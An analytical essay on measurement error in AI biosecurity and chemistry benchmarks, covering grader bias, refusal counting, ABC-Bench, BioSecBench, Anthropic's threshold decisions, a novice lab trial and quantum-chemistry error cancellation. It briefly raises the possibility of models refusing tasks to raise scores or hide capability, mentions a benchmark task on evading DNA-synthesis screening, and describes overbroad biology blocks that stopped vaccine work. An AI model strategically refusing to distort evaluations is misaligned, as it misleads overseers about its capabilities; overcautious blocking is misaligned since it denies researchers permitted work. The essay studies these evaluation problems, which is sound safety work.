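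An upper bound for the tested agent may not be an upper bound for the model. CORE-Bench showed that a different framework can nearly double a model's score. Refusing tasks that it could do also lowers a model's score. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic therefore took several scores from an earlier version without the usual safety training. For Opus 5, it tested several versions and reported the highest score on each test. Taking the highest of several scores biases the result upwards, which is reasonable for ruling out a capability but makes the result poor evidence that the model is above a threshold.

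Anthropic mostly avoids the problem for CB-1. It finds it hard to say with full confidence whether recent models meet the threshold, so it treats them as if they do. It explains that the exact answer matters less once the safeguards are in place. But Anthropic still claims that its models are below the CB-2 threshold, and that claim needs an upper bound on their capability.

### What each bias leads to

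Deflation gives false reassurance. The strict grader from the audit section has a false-pass rate α of 0.10 and a false-fail rate β of 0.15. With this grader, an agent exactly at the threshold (θ = 0.75) scores only 0.66, and an agent needs a true rate of 0.87 to score 0.75. If the developer compares the raw score with 0.75, every model with a true rate between 0.75 and 0.87 will look safe. Deflation is largest for strong agents, so it mostly affects the models most likely to be dangerous.

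Inflation leads to needless restrictions. In the earlier illustration, a tolerance of a factor of 1.5 gave an α of 0.44 and a β of 0.01. With those values, an agent needs a true rate of only 0.56 to reach the danger threshold of 0.75, so every agent with a true rate between 0.56 and 0.75 will look dangerous when it isn't.

A developer might accept that for the sake of safety, but inflation is less safe than it sounds because it raises the scores of weak models most, which makes later progress look smaller. With the same lenient grader, a model with a true rate of 0.20 scores 0.55 and one with a true rate of 0.80 scores 0.88. The second model produces sound work four times as often, but its score is only about 60% higher.

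This matters because developers make decisions based on how much a model has improved. Under its policy, Anthropic must publish a separate risk analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. It may also skip expensive human trials for a model that doesn't advance the frontier, as it did for Opus 5. The company doesn't base either decision on a single score, but if false passes had raised its older models' scores, the newer models' improvement would look smaller, which would favour testing them less.

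Changing the grader between models can hide growth. Suppose the lenient grader gives an old model with a true rate of 0.40 a score of 0.66, and the developer then switches to an accurate grader, which gives a new model its true rate of 0.66. The scores are the same, although the true rate has risen by nearly two thirds. Regrading the old model's saved answers with the new grader would reveal the change. Even a small update can affect a comparison. When Anthropic updated its version of a virology question set, Opus 5's score went from 0.59 to 0.55 and Mythos 5's from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order, though the company doesn't consider differences of this size meaningful.

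### Errors over several steps

A harmful project, like a legitimate one, takes many steps, and Anthropic writes that it studies whether a model can help through the whole process. If a benchmark tests the steps separately, somebody has to combine the rates. When a project has five independent steps and the agent does sound work on each with probability 0.8, the whole chain succeeds with probability

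0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

If false passes raise the measured rate to 0.9 per step, the five-step chain appears to succeed 59% of the time. If false fails lower the rate to 0.7, the chain appears to succeed 17% of the time. An error of 0.1 per step therefore nearly doubles or halves the estimate. Uncertainty also grows over the chain, so the audited interval of 0.735 to 0.870 per step becomes 0.21 to 0.50 for all five steps.

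Independence is often a poor assumption. Some projects are easier than others at every step. If half of all projects have a success rate of 0.95 per step and the other half 0.65, the average per step is still 0.8, but a five-step chain succeeds 44% of the time. The steps may also differ in difficulty. With four steps at 0.95 and one at 0.40, the average is 0.84, which would give the chain a 42% chance of success (0.84⁵). The real figure is 33%, because the one hard step limits the whole project.

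The chain's success rate depends most on whether people can see failures. If every failure is loud and the user can try each step up to three times, the success rate per step rises from 0.8 to 0.992, and the chain succeeds 96% of the time. If failures are silent, nobody knows that a step needs repeating, and the chain's success rate stays at 33%. Real projects fall somewhere between these two cases, since an early fault may show up later as an odd result, and the user can then go back.

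The simple product can therefore be too high or too low, so it can't bound either claim. Testing the whole chain is more reliable, but it costs more and gives fewer runs. If that isn't possible, an evaluator should at least report the rate for each step and say which steps show the user when they fail.

### Whether one lucky success is enough

The reason given at the start for measuring sound work was that scientists need answers they can trust. One could object that an attacker doesn't need a reliable assistant. If an agent is wrong nine times out of ten, the attacker can keep trying and use the one correct result. On this view, a false pass is still a success, and subtracting it from the score understates the danger.

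The objection is sound when wrong results are easy to recognise and there is time for many attempts, as with the battery engineer who can measure each electrolyte. If an agent suggests a good electrolyte one time in ten, it has a 27% chance of suggesting at least one good electrolyte in three attempts and a 96% chance in 30.

Without a way to recognise the good result, the extra attempts are useless. The engineer has 30 suggestions, no reason to prefer one, and a 10% chance of picking a good one, as with a single attempt. Most real tests are between these extremes. Let q be the chance that a suggestion is good, and suppose the test accepts a good suggestion 95% of the time and a bad one with probability f. The chance that an accepted suggestion is good is then

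0.95q / (0.95q + f(1 − q))

With q = 0.1, it is 91% if the test accepts 1% of bad suggestions, 51% at 10%, and 17% at 50%. A test that accepts half of the bad suggestions leaves the engineer only slightly better off than having no test.

Recognising a wrong result also takes expertise. In its exercises with Mythos 5.1, Anthropic observed that people who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors more often, while those who didn't carried them forward. So a lucky success should be more useful to the well-funded team of scientists described in CB-2 than to the people with basic training described in CB-1. The team can probably afford more attempts too. Anthropic takes some comfort from the fact that catching the model's mistakes requires expertise, but that comfort is weaker for CB-2 because the team has some expertise, although perhaps not the rare kind needed.

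The reason for a false pass matters too, because some false passes wouldn't help anybody outside the test. An agent that picks the nearest of four options won't have those options in real work, and an answer that passes because the reference has the same fault is still wrong. But when the work is already known, a recalled answer may be just as useful as a calculated one. An evaluator who removes recalled answers may therefore lower the score too far in a test for CB-1, but is right to remove them in a test for CB-2, which concerns new work.

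So no single score fits every kind of user. A developer could report θ for users who have to trust the answer, and the chance of getting at least one result that really works in a realistic number of attempts for users who can test it. Experts have to check the results in both cases, because the grader passes some answers that would fail outside the evaluation. If the second figure is high and users have a cheap way to test results, a low θ shouldn't reassure anyone.

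### Caution and its costs

When the interval includes the threshold, as in the audit example, the developer still has to decide. The usual argument for restricting the model is that the two mistakes aren't equally bad. Let H be the cost of releasing a dangerous model without enough safeguards and C the cost of restricting a safe one. If P is the probability that the model is above the threshold, restricting it has the lower expected cost when

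P > C/(C + H)

If H is ten times C, the developer should restrict the model whenever P is more than about 9%. If we treat the audited estimate as a normal distribution and assume nothing else about the model, P is about 94%. The uncorrected score gives about 6%, so the audit changes the decision even for a developer who is already fairly cautious. The calculation assumes that the safeguards work and that somebody can put numbers on H and C, which is hard for a catastrophe that has never happened.

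Some evidence suggests that the threat is real. In September 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reported Anthropic's own account that it had blocked scientists whose use of its models could support weapons development. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* also cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably have active biological and chemical weapons programmes, and argues that capable actors know how to make dangerous work look like ordinary research.

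Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its model for general use, with almost all biology questions blocked. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August the company cut the blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology. This suggests that most of the original blocks had stopped questions the company was willing to answer. Some researchers in the fields still blocked work on vaccines and poisonings, so the restrictions can harm health as well as inconvenience users.

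Better-targeted restrictions lower C and make caution easier to justify. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one approach. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong biology safeguards, and organisations doing biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos 5.2, the same model with fewer restrictions. This lowers C less if small laboratories find it hard to apply or have to wait months for an answer.

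It's better to measure θ as accurately as possible and put any caution into the decision rule, where people can see it and argue about it. If the caution is built into the grader instead, for example through a wide tolerance meant to keep any dangerous model from scoring below the threshold, readers can't tell how much of the score is capability and how much is safety margin.

A developer can also avoid relying on a single cutoff. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes keeping CB-1 and CB-2 as red lines and adding warning levels between them, based on how far a model removes particular bottlenecks. Anthropic already does something similar. It applied expanded biology safeguards to Mythos 5.1 although it judged the model to be below CB-2, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes the same choice. With several levels, a five-point error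 in a score may put a model one level too high or too low, which is a smaller mistake than leaving out every extra safeguard. But a biased score can also put a model on the wrong side of each added level, so the levels would need to be further apart than the measurement error.

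## Assessments of biological uplift

An evaluator can check the biology tests behind such decisions by asking what each grader would wrongly accept or reject. Most of the tests have public descriptions detailed enough to suggest which error is more likely, but not how large it is.

### ABC-Bench and its grader

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and Active Site, which runs laboratory trials. Major AI companies use the benchmark to test their models. Two of its three tasks involve Gibson assembly, a standard way of joining pieces of DNA whose ends match. The third tests whether an agent could get a DNA order past suppliers' safety checks, and Liu and colleagues don't publish its instructions.

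In the robot task, the agent writes a program for a laboratory robot to carry out the assembly by moving small amounts of liquid between wells. The agent can read the kit's manual, search the web and try its program in the manufacturer's simulator. The grader checks whether the program runs, loads the right equipment, moves the right volumes and incubates the mixture correctly. In the fragment-design task, the agent divides a DNA sequence into pieces, and the grader checks that they would join into the original sequence and that a supplier could make them.

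Liu and colleagues ran eight models ten times on each task. These are the scores of four of them:

| | Robot program | Fragment design | Fragment-design attempts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.73 | 0.91 | 28% |
| Human experts | 0.20 | 0.33 | – |

The grader gives partial credit for each criterion, so a score of 0.73 doesn't mean that 73% of the programs would work. A program with one wrong volume could earn most of the marks and still fail to join any DNA.

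A perfect score can only be wrong by being too high, because the grader hasn't failed any sound work. Scores could be inflated here because neither grader tests the chemistry. The simulator tracks the robot's movements, and fragments that obey the design rules can still join badly in the tube. The top models' scores are therefore more likely to be slightly too high than too low. Checking this would require laboratory tests of a random sample of passing and failing answers for a harmless sequence.

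### The experts' low scores

The experts had a PhD in a relevant field or equivalent industry experience, at least two years of Python programming, and up to five hours per task. They averaged 0.33 on fragment design, but this was not a typical score. Liu and colleagues also publish the standard error of the average and each model's rank among the 12 experts. These figures fit together only if one expert got full marks, four scored about 0.75 and the other seven scored practically zero. The paper reports that every model beat the median expert, but on this task the median expert scored practically zero.

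Seven biologists with cloning experience scored zero. Because the grader gives partial credit, it's more likely that their programs produced nothing usable than that they knew nothing about designing fragments. Liu and colleagues found coding errors in several submissions, and they acknowledge that an expert would normally use a dedicated design tool or work by hand. The experts' scores probably understate their knowledge of biology, which exaggerates the models' lead without changing the models' own scores.

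Before scoring, the researchers corrected simple syntax errors in the experts' programs, such as wrong indentation. Most of these errors are loud, and an expert would find and fix them on the first run. Correcting them was reasonable because the agents had tools for finding their own errors. The corrections can't explain the models' lead, since they should only have raised the experts' scores.

But the correction makes the comparison harder to interpret. Someone had to decide which errors were simple, presumably knowing that a human had made them. In Python, wrong indentation can change what a program does without causing an error message, so correcting it could remove a silent error that would have counted against an agent. Liu and colleagues could resolve this by publishing the experts' scores before and after the corrections, and by applying the same corrections to the agents' programs.

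The experts also worked from an earlier version of the instructions, with more hints about the biology and a slightly different robot set-up. The researchers then revised the agents' version several times to get the best performance from the models. The hints should have helped the experts and the revisions should have helped the models, but nobody knows which effect was larger. A fairer comparison would let experts use their usual tools and give them feedback after the first task. Liu and colleagues think this feedback would have improved the experts' later work.

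### Three runs on a real robot

Liu and colleagues also tried the robot task in a laboratory with o4-mini-high, an OpenAI model from 2025. An assistant gave the model the kit's instructions, photographs of the robot's deck and a list of what was in each well. The model calculated the volumes and wrote the program. If the program wouldn't load, the assistant passed on the exact error message, and the model consistently fixed the problem in one revision. The assistant then ran the program unchanged. In all three experiments, sequencing confirmed that the DNA had joined correctly.

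This was a higher success rate than in simulation. Liu and colleagues suspect that the model didn't always test its work thoroughly in the simulator, although it could have. On the real robot, the assistant kept returning errors to the model until none were left. If they are right, the simulated grader correctly failed programs with loud errors that the agent could have fixed. The simulated score would then be accurate for the agent working alone but too low for the same model with a persistent helper. The change of framework in CORE-Bench had a similar effect.

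The grader may also demand more accuracy than the experiment needs. A DNA assembly usually tolerates some error in the volumes, so a program that fails the simulated test could still produce the right DNA. Either explanation means the simulated score understates what the model can achieve. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by taking programs that failed in simulation, fixing only the errors that stop them loading, and running them on a real robot.

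Three successes in three runs are weak evidence of reliability, because they are compatible with a true success rate as low as 37% (0.05^(1/3)) at 95% confidence. The laboratory test also used a different robot and kit, and the DNA to be inserted was the manufacturer's control sample, which should be easy to assemble. The size of the gap is unknown because o4-mini-high is not among the eight models with published scores.

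Copying an error message was a minor form of human help, because it takes no knowledge of biology and an agent connected to the robot could read the message itself. But people also set up the equipment, put the assembled DNA into bacteria and had it sequenced. The runs show that the model could program one step of an experiment, but they provide no evidence about whether it could do the rest.

### Refusals and the denominator

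A refused attempt has no answer to grade, so the evaluator has to decide how to count it. Liu and colleagues leave refusals out, so Claude Opus 4.6's perfect score in fragment design covers only the 42% of attempts it didn't refuse. If refusals counted as failures, it would score 0.42. GPT-5.4 would score 0.66 if its refusals counted as failures and 0.94 if they counted as full successes. On the third task, three of the eight models refused every attempt and so have no score.

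*BioSecBench-Surveillance* (Bhasin, Flyangolts and colleagues, 2026) reports refusal rates in more detail. The benchmark has 100 defensive tasks in which an agent analyses genetic data, such as from patients or wastewater, to identify pathogens and track their spread. Each of 16 combinations of model and framework attempted every task three times.

Grok models never refused. Claude models refused between 18% and 31% of the time, depending on the model and framework. On the same tasks, OpenAI's models refused 27% to 29% of the time in a framework called PI but 8% to 9% in OpenAI's Codex. Part of a model's apparent caution therefore comes from the framework.

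The pass rate excludes refusals. By this measure, Claude Opus 4.8 with PI and GPT-5.5 with Codex tied for first place at 50.2%, but the Claude score covers only 83 of the 100 tasks. Counting refusals as failures lowers the Claude score to about 42% and the GPT-5.5 score to about 46%.

The effect also depends on which tasks a model refuses. Suppose an agent could do 50 of 100 tasks but refuses 20:

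| Tasks it refuses | Score with refusals left out | Score with refusals as failures |
|---|---|---|
| 20 it would have failed | 62.5% | 50% |
| 10 it would have failed, 10 it would have passed | 50% | 40% |
| 20 it would have passed | 37.5% | 30% |

Bhasin and colleagues point out that a model could raise its score by refusing tasks it is likely to fail, though they found no sign of this in the models they tested. In a test for dangerous capabilities, the greater worry is that a safety-trained model might refuse the tasks that would reveal the most about what it can do. Leaving those refusals out would lower the score, and counting them as failures would lower it further.

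A refusal is as useless as a failure to a scientist who wants help, so it makes sense to count it as one when measuring usefulness. A danger threshold, however, concerns what the model could do if it didn't refuse. To claim that a model is below the threshold, an evaluator should either count every refusal as a success or test a version without the safety training. In both cases, the report should give the number of refusals.

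Refusals aside, false fails are probably the larger problem in this benchmark. The grader checks only the final answer and passes it only if every required part is correct. Bhasin and colleagues read the records and found that agents nearly always chose the right programs but made wrong choices about reference data, thresholds or filters. Many of these choices are silent tool errors, but a few may be defensible and still put the answer outside the tolerance, as happened in BixBench. The builders tried to write tasks whose answers don't depend on the choice of tool. Having independent specialists attempt the tasks, as LatchBio arranged for SpatialBench, would show whether the builders succeeded.

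The builders also removed all clues in filenames and labels to prevent false passes. Sometimes these clues were enough for an agent to name the organism and give the expected answer without doing the analysis.

### Computational biology in system cards

For CB-2, the threshold for new weapons, Anthropic uses two automated tests made with Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company. Neither test involves a weapon or requires an agent to match a reference workflow.

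In the first problem, the agent gets a set of RNA sequences, each with a number from an unnamed experiment. It has to predict the numbers for other sequences and design new sequences that would have high numbers. Since 2018, Dyno has given the same problem to 57 people who work in machine learning and biology. The predictions are scored by rank correlation, which measures only whether the agent puts the sequences in the right order. An agent whose predictions were all double the true values would still get a perfect score, which is acceptable if the aim is to pick the best candidates.

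The design score is the value of the best sequence the agent proposes. This resembles pass@k, since one lucky design among many poor ones is enough for a high score. Anthropic now also reports the median of all designs, which it finds better at separating recent AI models. If a computer model supplies the values for new sequences, a design that exploits a flaw in that model would also be a false pass. Making and measuring a few of the winning sequences would reveal this.

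The second test concerns AAV, a harmless virus that gene therapies use to carry DNA into cells. The agent receives 1,000 altered versions of the virus's outer shell and estimates the probability that each will assemble. The score is the chance that the agent gives a higher probability to a shell that assembles than to one that doesn't, so guessing scores 0.5. The correct answers come from laboratory measurements, so they can't contain the same error as an agent that misreads a software manual. The data in both tests are unpublished, so recall is unlikely to help.

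Claude Mythos 5.1 did well on both tests. On the RNA problem, its average was above the 75th percentile of the human participants, which is the first of Anthropic's two levels of notable performance. It did not reach the second level, an average above the best human, although a single run beat the best human at prediction. Using only its own knowledge, it outperformed a specialised protein model on the AAV problem. Anthropic treats both tests as early indicators that are necessary but not sufficient, so a high score doesn't put a model over the threshold.

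These graders are harder to fool than a script that accepts answers within a set tolerance, and bias is more likely to come from limits on how much work the agent can do. In the RNA test, an agent gets two hours of tool use and a million tokens (units of text) per attempt. Anthropic also tried a longer version with 24 hours, two million tokens and eight earlier attempts to learn from, and Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure. It's unclear how much of the gain came from the extra time rather than the earlier attempts. Running the original problem with several time and token budgets would separate these effects.

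OpenAI has added tests with similar strengths and weaknesses. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes the company's description of Bio-Probe, in which a model predicts whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. Academics supplied 21 results they hadn't yet shared publicly, so a model can't have read the answers. But with so few results, a model that predicted 15 correctly could have a true success rate anywhere from about 48% to 89%. In another test from the same card, GPT-6.2 Astra carries out simulated laboratory work on three harmless organisms. Its score is uncertain for the same reason as the robot task's, since a simulator can be stricter or more lenient than a real laboratory.

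### The decision on Claude Mythos 5.1

Automated scores now count for less in these decisions because models do so well on them. In its February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic wrote that it was increasingly difficult to confidently rule out that a model had crossed its thresholds, partly because Opus 4.6 scored high on the tests meant for that purpose. By June, Anthropic considered its CB-2 decision on Claude Mythos 5 "much less clear" than for earlier models. It thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

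Anthropic says Mythos 5.1 is modestly more capable than Mythos 5 but judged that it also falls short of CB-2. Besides the weak ideas and poor strategic judgement mentioned earlier, the company's reasons are that the model sometimes misreports what published studies concluded and that it states guesses as if they were firm estimates. Both errors look plausible, and only someone who knows the field would catch them, so they are the conversational equivalent of silent errors in software.

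The evidence comes from a small number of experts, who rated the model's help from 0 to 4, where 4 means insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median rating was 2. Two of the three chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it 0. Nobody gave it a 4. With only three chemists who disagree this much, the result would depend heavily on whom Anthropic asked.

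One exercise came close to testing CB-2 directly, and its results point partly the other way. Five teams, each pairing a biologist with an expert in using AI models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop against an engineered plant disease. Two of the biologists specialized in plant disease. Their teams scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the specialist teams' plans from the others, and the best non-specialist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure.

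Anthropic agrees with the organisers that the non-specialists largely overcame their lack of expertise, which is close to what CB-2 means by replacing an expert. The evidence is limited, however, because only five teams took part and they produced plans on paper rather than working results. No team worked without the model, so the exercise can't show how much the model contributed, although seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without it.

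The outside review of the decision agrees, based on the public evidence, that Mythos 5.1 probably doesn't cross CB-2. Its main criticism is that the conclusion depends too much on the subjective ratings of a few experts, perhaps fewer than ten. Its other concerns are that Anthropic has introduced no new automated test for CB-2 since May 2026 and has reported no independent assessment of the model's biological and chemical risks, although outside testers did examine other risks.

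The review also argues that the RNA test may understate the model's ability because the human participants had two to ten times the resources. It bases this figure on a price of $50 for a million tokens and a researcher's pay of $150 to $250 an hour. At two to three hours of work, those prices would give a ratio of 6 to 15. Money is a crude way to compare a person's effort with a model's, but the review reasonably asks Anthropic to show how the score changes as the budget grows.

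The human evaluations are more likely to understate than overstate the model's capabilities. Participants generally used an earlier version without safety training, which occasionally refused or underperformed on biology tasks. Anthropic suspects that the weaknesses were more pronounced in that version than in the final one, and adds that even experienced researchers find it difficult to get the most out of a model. These problems modestly reduced the company's confidence, but they matter more when the previous model was already a close case. A larger exercise would provide stronger evidence if it randomly assigned the final model to some teams and used outside graders who didn't know which teams had it.

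### A randomised trial with novices

Hands-on laboratory work provides a check that doesn't depend on a software grader. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. Earlier hands-on studies had ten participants or fewer.

Active Site recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. It randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the best AI models of mid-2025, without the filters that block dangerous requests. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks and worked alone on five tasks, including measuring liquids, growing human cells and joining DNA. Together, the tasks stand in for the work of producing a virus. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

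Blinding helps to keep the assessment's error rates the same in both groups. When the rates are the same, errors shrink the measured difference between the groups but can't reverse it, as with two agents marked by the same grader. The comparison between agents and experts in ABC-Bench lacks this protection, because its grader probably failed the two for different reasons. In the trial, the assessors also relied on physical measurements such as cell counts and DNA sequencing, so both error rates should be low.

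| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The difference in the first row could easily be due to chance. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which is consistent with either a large harm or a large benefit. The difference in growing cells was close to statistical significance (P = 0.059) and became significant when the researchers counted only people who attended nearly every session.

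After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one model and estimated that AI raised the success rate on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They also tracked progress through 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of participants reached the step with AI than without it. This suggests a modest benefit, but the evidence is weaker than the count implies because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones.

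Success rates in the trial were lower than expected, which left it too small to reliably detect a doubling. The researchers had expected success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and outside forecasters had expected 12% and 27%. With a rate as low as 6.6%, a trial would need roughly 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling.

Scores on written tests had pointed to a bigger effect. METR (2026) notes that OpenAI's o3, which was used in the trial, outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. The trial suggests that such scores overstate how much a model helps a novice in practice, even if the grader marked every answer correctly. Hong and colleagues offer two explanations. Experts wrote the questions in the tests, whereas novices may not know what to ask or how to recognise a bad answer. Laboratory work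 also depends on manual skill, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

Bad advice was also part of the problem. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues analysed the participants' conversations for SecureBio and the research organisation RAND in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026), and found that the models often gave incorrect advice, such as recommending the wrong pieces of DNA. Such advice is a silent error to a novice because it reads as well as good advice and the failure appears only days later at the bench.

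Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 give more accurate advice, so the trial probably understates how much models could help novices now. It may have understated the help available even in 2025, since participants had only four hours of training with the models and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work. But Active Site provided a fully equipped laboratory and materials, which a real novice would have to obtain, and participants didn't have to combine the tasks into one project. A repeat with current models and several hundred people would answer the question about novices much better.

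Trials of this kind provide little evidence about experts, who matter most for CB-2. Nobody with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience could take part. Experts might gain less from a model because they already know much of the information it provides, or more because they can spot its mistakes and ask better questions. The plant-disease exercise gives some support to both ideas, since the non-specialists nearly caught up with the specialists, and the specialists noticed details that the model had missed. A trial with experienced biologists would also need harder tasks, because improvement is hard to measure in people who already succeed at nearly everything.

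## Assessments of chemical uplift

In chemistry tests, unlike most of the biology tests, errors in a calculation can cancel out and leave the right answer. A program that computes the energy of a molecule relies on several approximations, and one may make the result too high while another makes it too low.

### Two errors that cancel

A simple example is the binding energy of two water molecules, which is the energy needed to pull the pair apart. A program calculates it by comparing the energy of the pair with the energy of two separate molecules. The accepted value is 4.99 kcal/mol, according to the reference data in *Extension of the B3LYP* (2013). Chemists often treat an error below 1 kcal/mol as good enough, so suppose the grader accepts answers within that margin.

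The user has to choose a basis set and a method, which determines how the program treats the forces between electrons. In Hartree–Fock, one of the oldest methods, each electron responds only to the average effect of the others. This leaves out electron correlation, the way electrons continually avoid one another. Correlation produces London dispersion, a weak attraction between neighbouring molecules, so Hartree–Fock usually underestimates how strongly they bind.

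The basis set is the set of mathematical functions that the program combines to describe the electrons. A small one saves computing time but describes each molecule poorly. *Systematic Evaluation of Counterpoise Correction in Density Functional Theory* (Gray, Bowling and Herbert, 2022) explains that when two molecules are close together, the program can use the functions of each to improve its description of the other. This lowers the calculated energy of the pair but not of the separate molecules, so the calculated binding is too strong. Chemists call this basis-set superposition error.

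Feller, a computational chemist, estimated that Hartree–Fock with an unlimited basis set gives 3.55 kcal/mol for the water pair, about 1.4 too low. In NIST's *Calculated Energies of Hydrogen Bonds (0K)* (2022), Hartree–Fock gives 15.4 kJ/mol for a similar pair, water and dimethyl ether, with a popular small basis set and 10.0 with a much larger one, a difference of about 1.3 kcal/mol. If the small set adds as much to the water pair, the result is about 4.8 kcal/mol, and the grader passes it.

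The cancellation is luck. With an even smaller basis set from the same NIST table, the excess is 6.1 kcal/mol, which would put the water pair near 9.7 kcal/mol. A newer method doesn't guarantee a good result either. *Water Dimer*, a student exercise from Mississippi State University, uses a small basis set with B3LYP, a newer method that also lacks dispersion, and gets 8.27 kcal/mol.

PBE, another widely used method without dispersion, does better. In a test by the developers of OpenMX, a simulation program, it gave 5.57 kcal/mol with a small basis set, and 5.21 after they corrected for the borrowed functions. Both values would pass. But *Hybrid approach predicts a lower binding energy for benzene on water ice* (2024) reports that PBE with dispersion added binds the water pair about 10% too strongly. If adding dispersion makes the result less accurate, another error was probably compensating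 for its absence.

### Adding a second test case

The fault appears in calculations on two stacked benzene molecules. Benzene is a flat ring of six carbon atoms, and the stacked pair is a standard example of dispersion, as *The role of charge resonances in the benzene dimer* (2025) notes. The accepted binding energy for the slightly offset stack is 2.65 kcal/mol. According to Gray and colleagues, methods of PBE's type can fail to predict any binding for a benzene pair, and Hartree–Fock does no better.

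If the method provides no binding, the basis-set error would have to supply the whole 2.65 kcal/mol to give the right answer. Sure, Brandenburg and Grimme, in *Small Atomic Orbital Basis Set First-Principles Quantum Chemical Methods*, found that with basis sets of this size, the error can exceed 40% of the binding energy. Here 40% is about 1.1 kcal/mol, which leaves the answer about 1.6 too low:

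| | Water pair | Stacked benzene pair |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted value (kcal/mol) | 4.99 | 2.65 |
| Hartree–Fock, very large basis set | 3.55 | No binding |
| Hartree–Fock, small basis set (rough estimate) | 4.8 | 1.1 or less |
| Verdict with a tolerance of 1 kcal/mol | Pass | Fail |

A grader that tests only water passes this recipe, but one that also tests benzene rejects it. Adding another hydrogen-bonded pair like water would help much less than adding benzene, because the second case has to depend on the force that water barely tests.

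Sure and colleagues found the same pattern in crystals. With B3LYP and a small basis set, the two errors roughly cancelled in crystals held together by a mixture of hydrogen bonds and dispersion. The calculations bound ice too strongly and crystals held together purely by dispersion too weakly. Over 22 small pairs of molecules, correcting both errors reduced the average error of B3LYP with a popular small basis set from 2.67 to 0.88 kcal/mol.

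A task writer can also vary the distance between the molecules. Dispersion weakens with the sixth power of the distance, while the basis-set error shrinks exponentially, so even if the two cancelled perfectly at benzene's normal spacing, they wouldn't cancel when the molecules were closer together or further apart.

The agent could also correct each error separately. The counterpoise correction recomputes each molecule alone with the other molecule's basis functions available, so that both sides of the comparison use the same basis set. Gray and colleagues consider it mandatory with small basis sets, to show that a result doesn't depend on errors cancelling. The correction would bring the Hartree–Fock answer for water back down towards 3.55, outside the tolerance. But it changed the OpenMX result by only 0.36 kcal/mol and can't reveal missing dispersion, so the benzene test is still necessary.

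The same approach works for other approximations. *A synthetic pseudopotential benchmark for testing production pseudopotentials* examines the simplified atoms that many programs use to save time. For carbon tetrafluoride, one set had errors of opposite sign for carbon and fluorine, which partly cancelled. The researchers could see this only because they replaced one simplified atom at a time.

Agents may pick up unreliable recipes from the literature. Sure and colleagues searched for papers that used B3LYP and found that between 2005 and 2015, small basis sets outnumbered the next size up by about three to one. In *Why the standard B3LYP/6-31G\* model chemistry should not be used*, Kruse, Goerigk and Grimme (2012) attribute the relatively good results of one such combination to compensating errors. A benchmark builder who takes reference answers from older calculations could therefore introduce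 the same fault that the agent's answer has.

### Valid methods that look wrong

Failing every calculation in which errors cancel would be a mistake. Sure and colleagues note that almost all quantum chemistry relies on errors that are the same before and after a reaction, so they cancel when the chemist subtracts one energy from the other. This is sound when there is reason to expect the errors to match. Some chemists average the corrected and uncorrected binding energies because the true value usually lies between them. Gray and colleagues note that, for high-accuracy methods, this average approaches the right answer faster than either value alone.

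Gray and colleagues found that small basis sets give nearly the same binding energies as very large ones if the user applies the counterpoise correction and a method suited to weak interactions. A strict checklist that requires a large basis set, which seems reasonable after the water example, could reject such work.

The checklist item "Adds a standard dispersion correction" has a similar problem. *Extension of the B3LYP* describes an unusual alternative that alters the potential around each atom to imitate dispersion and offset much of the basis-set error. With a fairly small basis set, its average error over 22 pairs was 0.27 kcal/mol, and its errors for water and stacked benzene were both within 0.4 kcal/mol. Sure and colleagues warn that the imitated dispersion doesn't weaken correctly at long distances. A specialist would therefore accept the method for molecules in contact but not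 for molecules far apart, a distinction that few checklists would make.

Equivalent answers can also look different. The SMILES strings "CCO" and "OCC" both describe ethanol, read from opposite ends, but a script that compares text would mark one of them wrong. A correct binding energy for the water pair can fail too, because some chemists report binding energies as negative and others as positive, and because the accepted value is 4.99 in kcal/mol but 20.9 in kJ/mol. An agent that includes the vibrations the molecules retain at absolute zero will get a noticeably smaller number, which is correct if the question didn't say to leave them out.

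### ChemArgus

*ChemArgus* (Guo, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of difficult chemistry problems that addresses part of this issue. Before an AI judge sees an answer, fixed programs convert structures, equations and computed values to a standard form and check whether they are chemically equivalent to the reference answer, so two ways of writing the same molecule get the same mark.

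The rule for equivalence must be neither too strict nor too loose. If it ignores the three-dimensional arrangement of atoms, it will treat the two mirror-image forms of the amino acid alanine as the same molecule, which is wrong for a question about how an enzyme handles them. If it requires a matching arrangement when the question didn't specify one, it will reject correct answers. The task writer can test the rule on pairs that should match and pairs that shouldn't.

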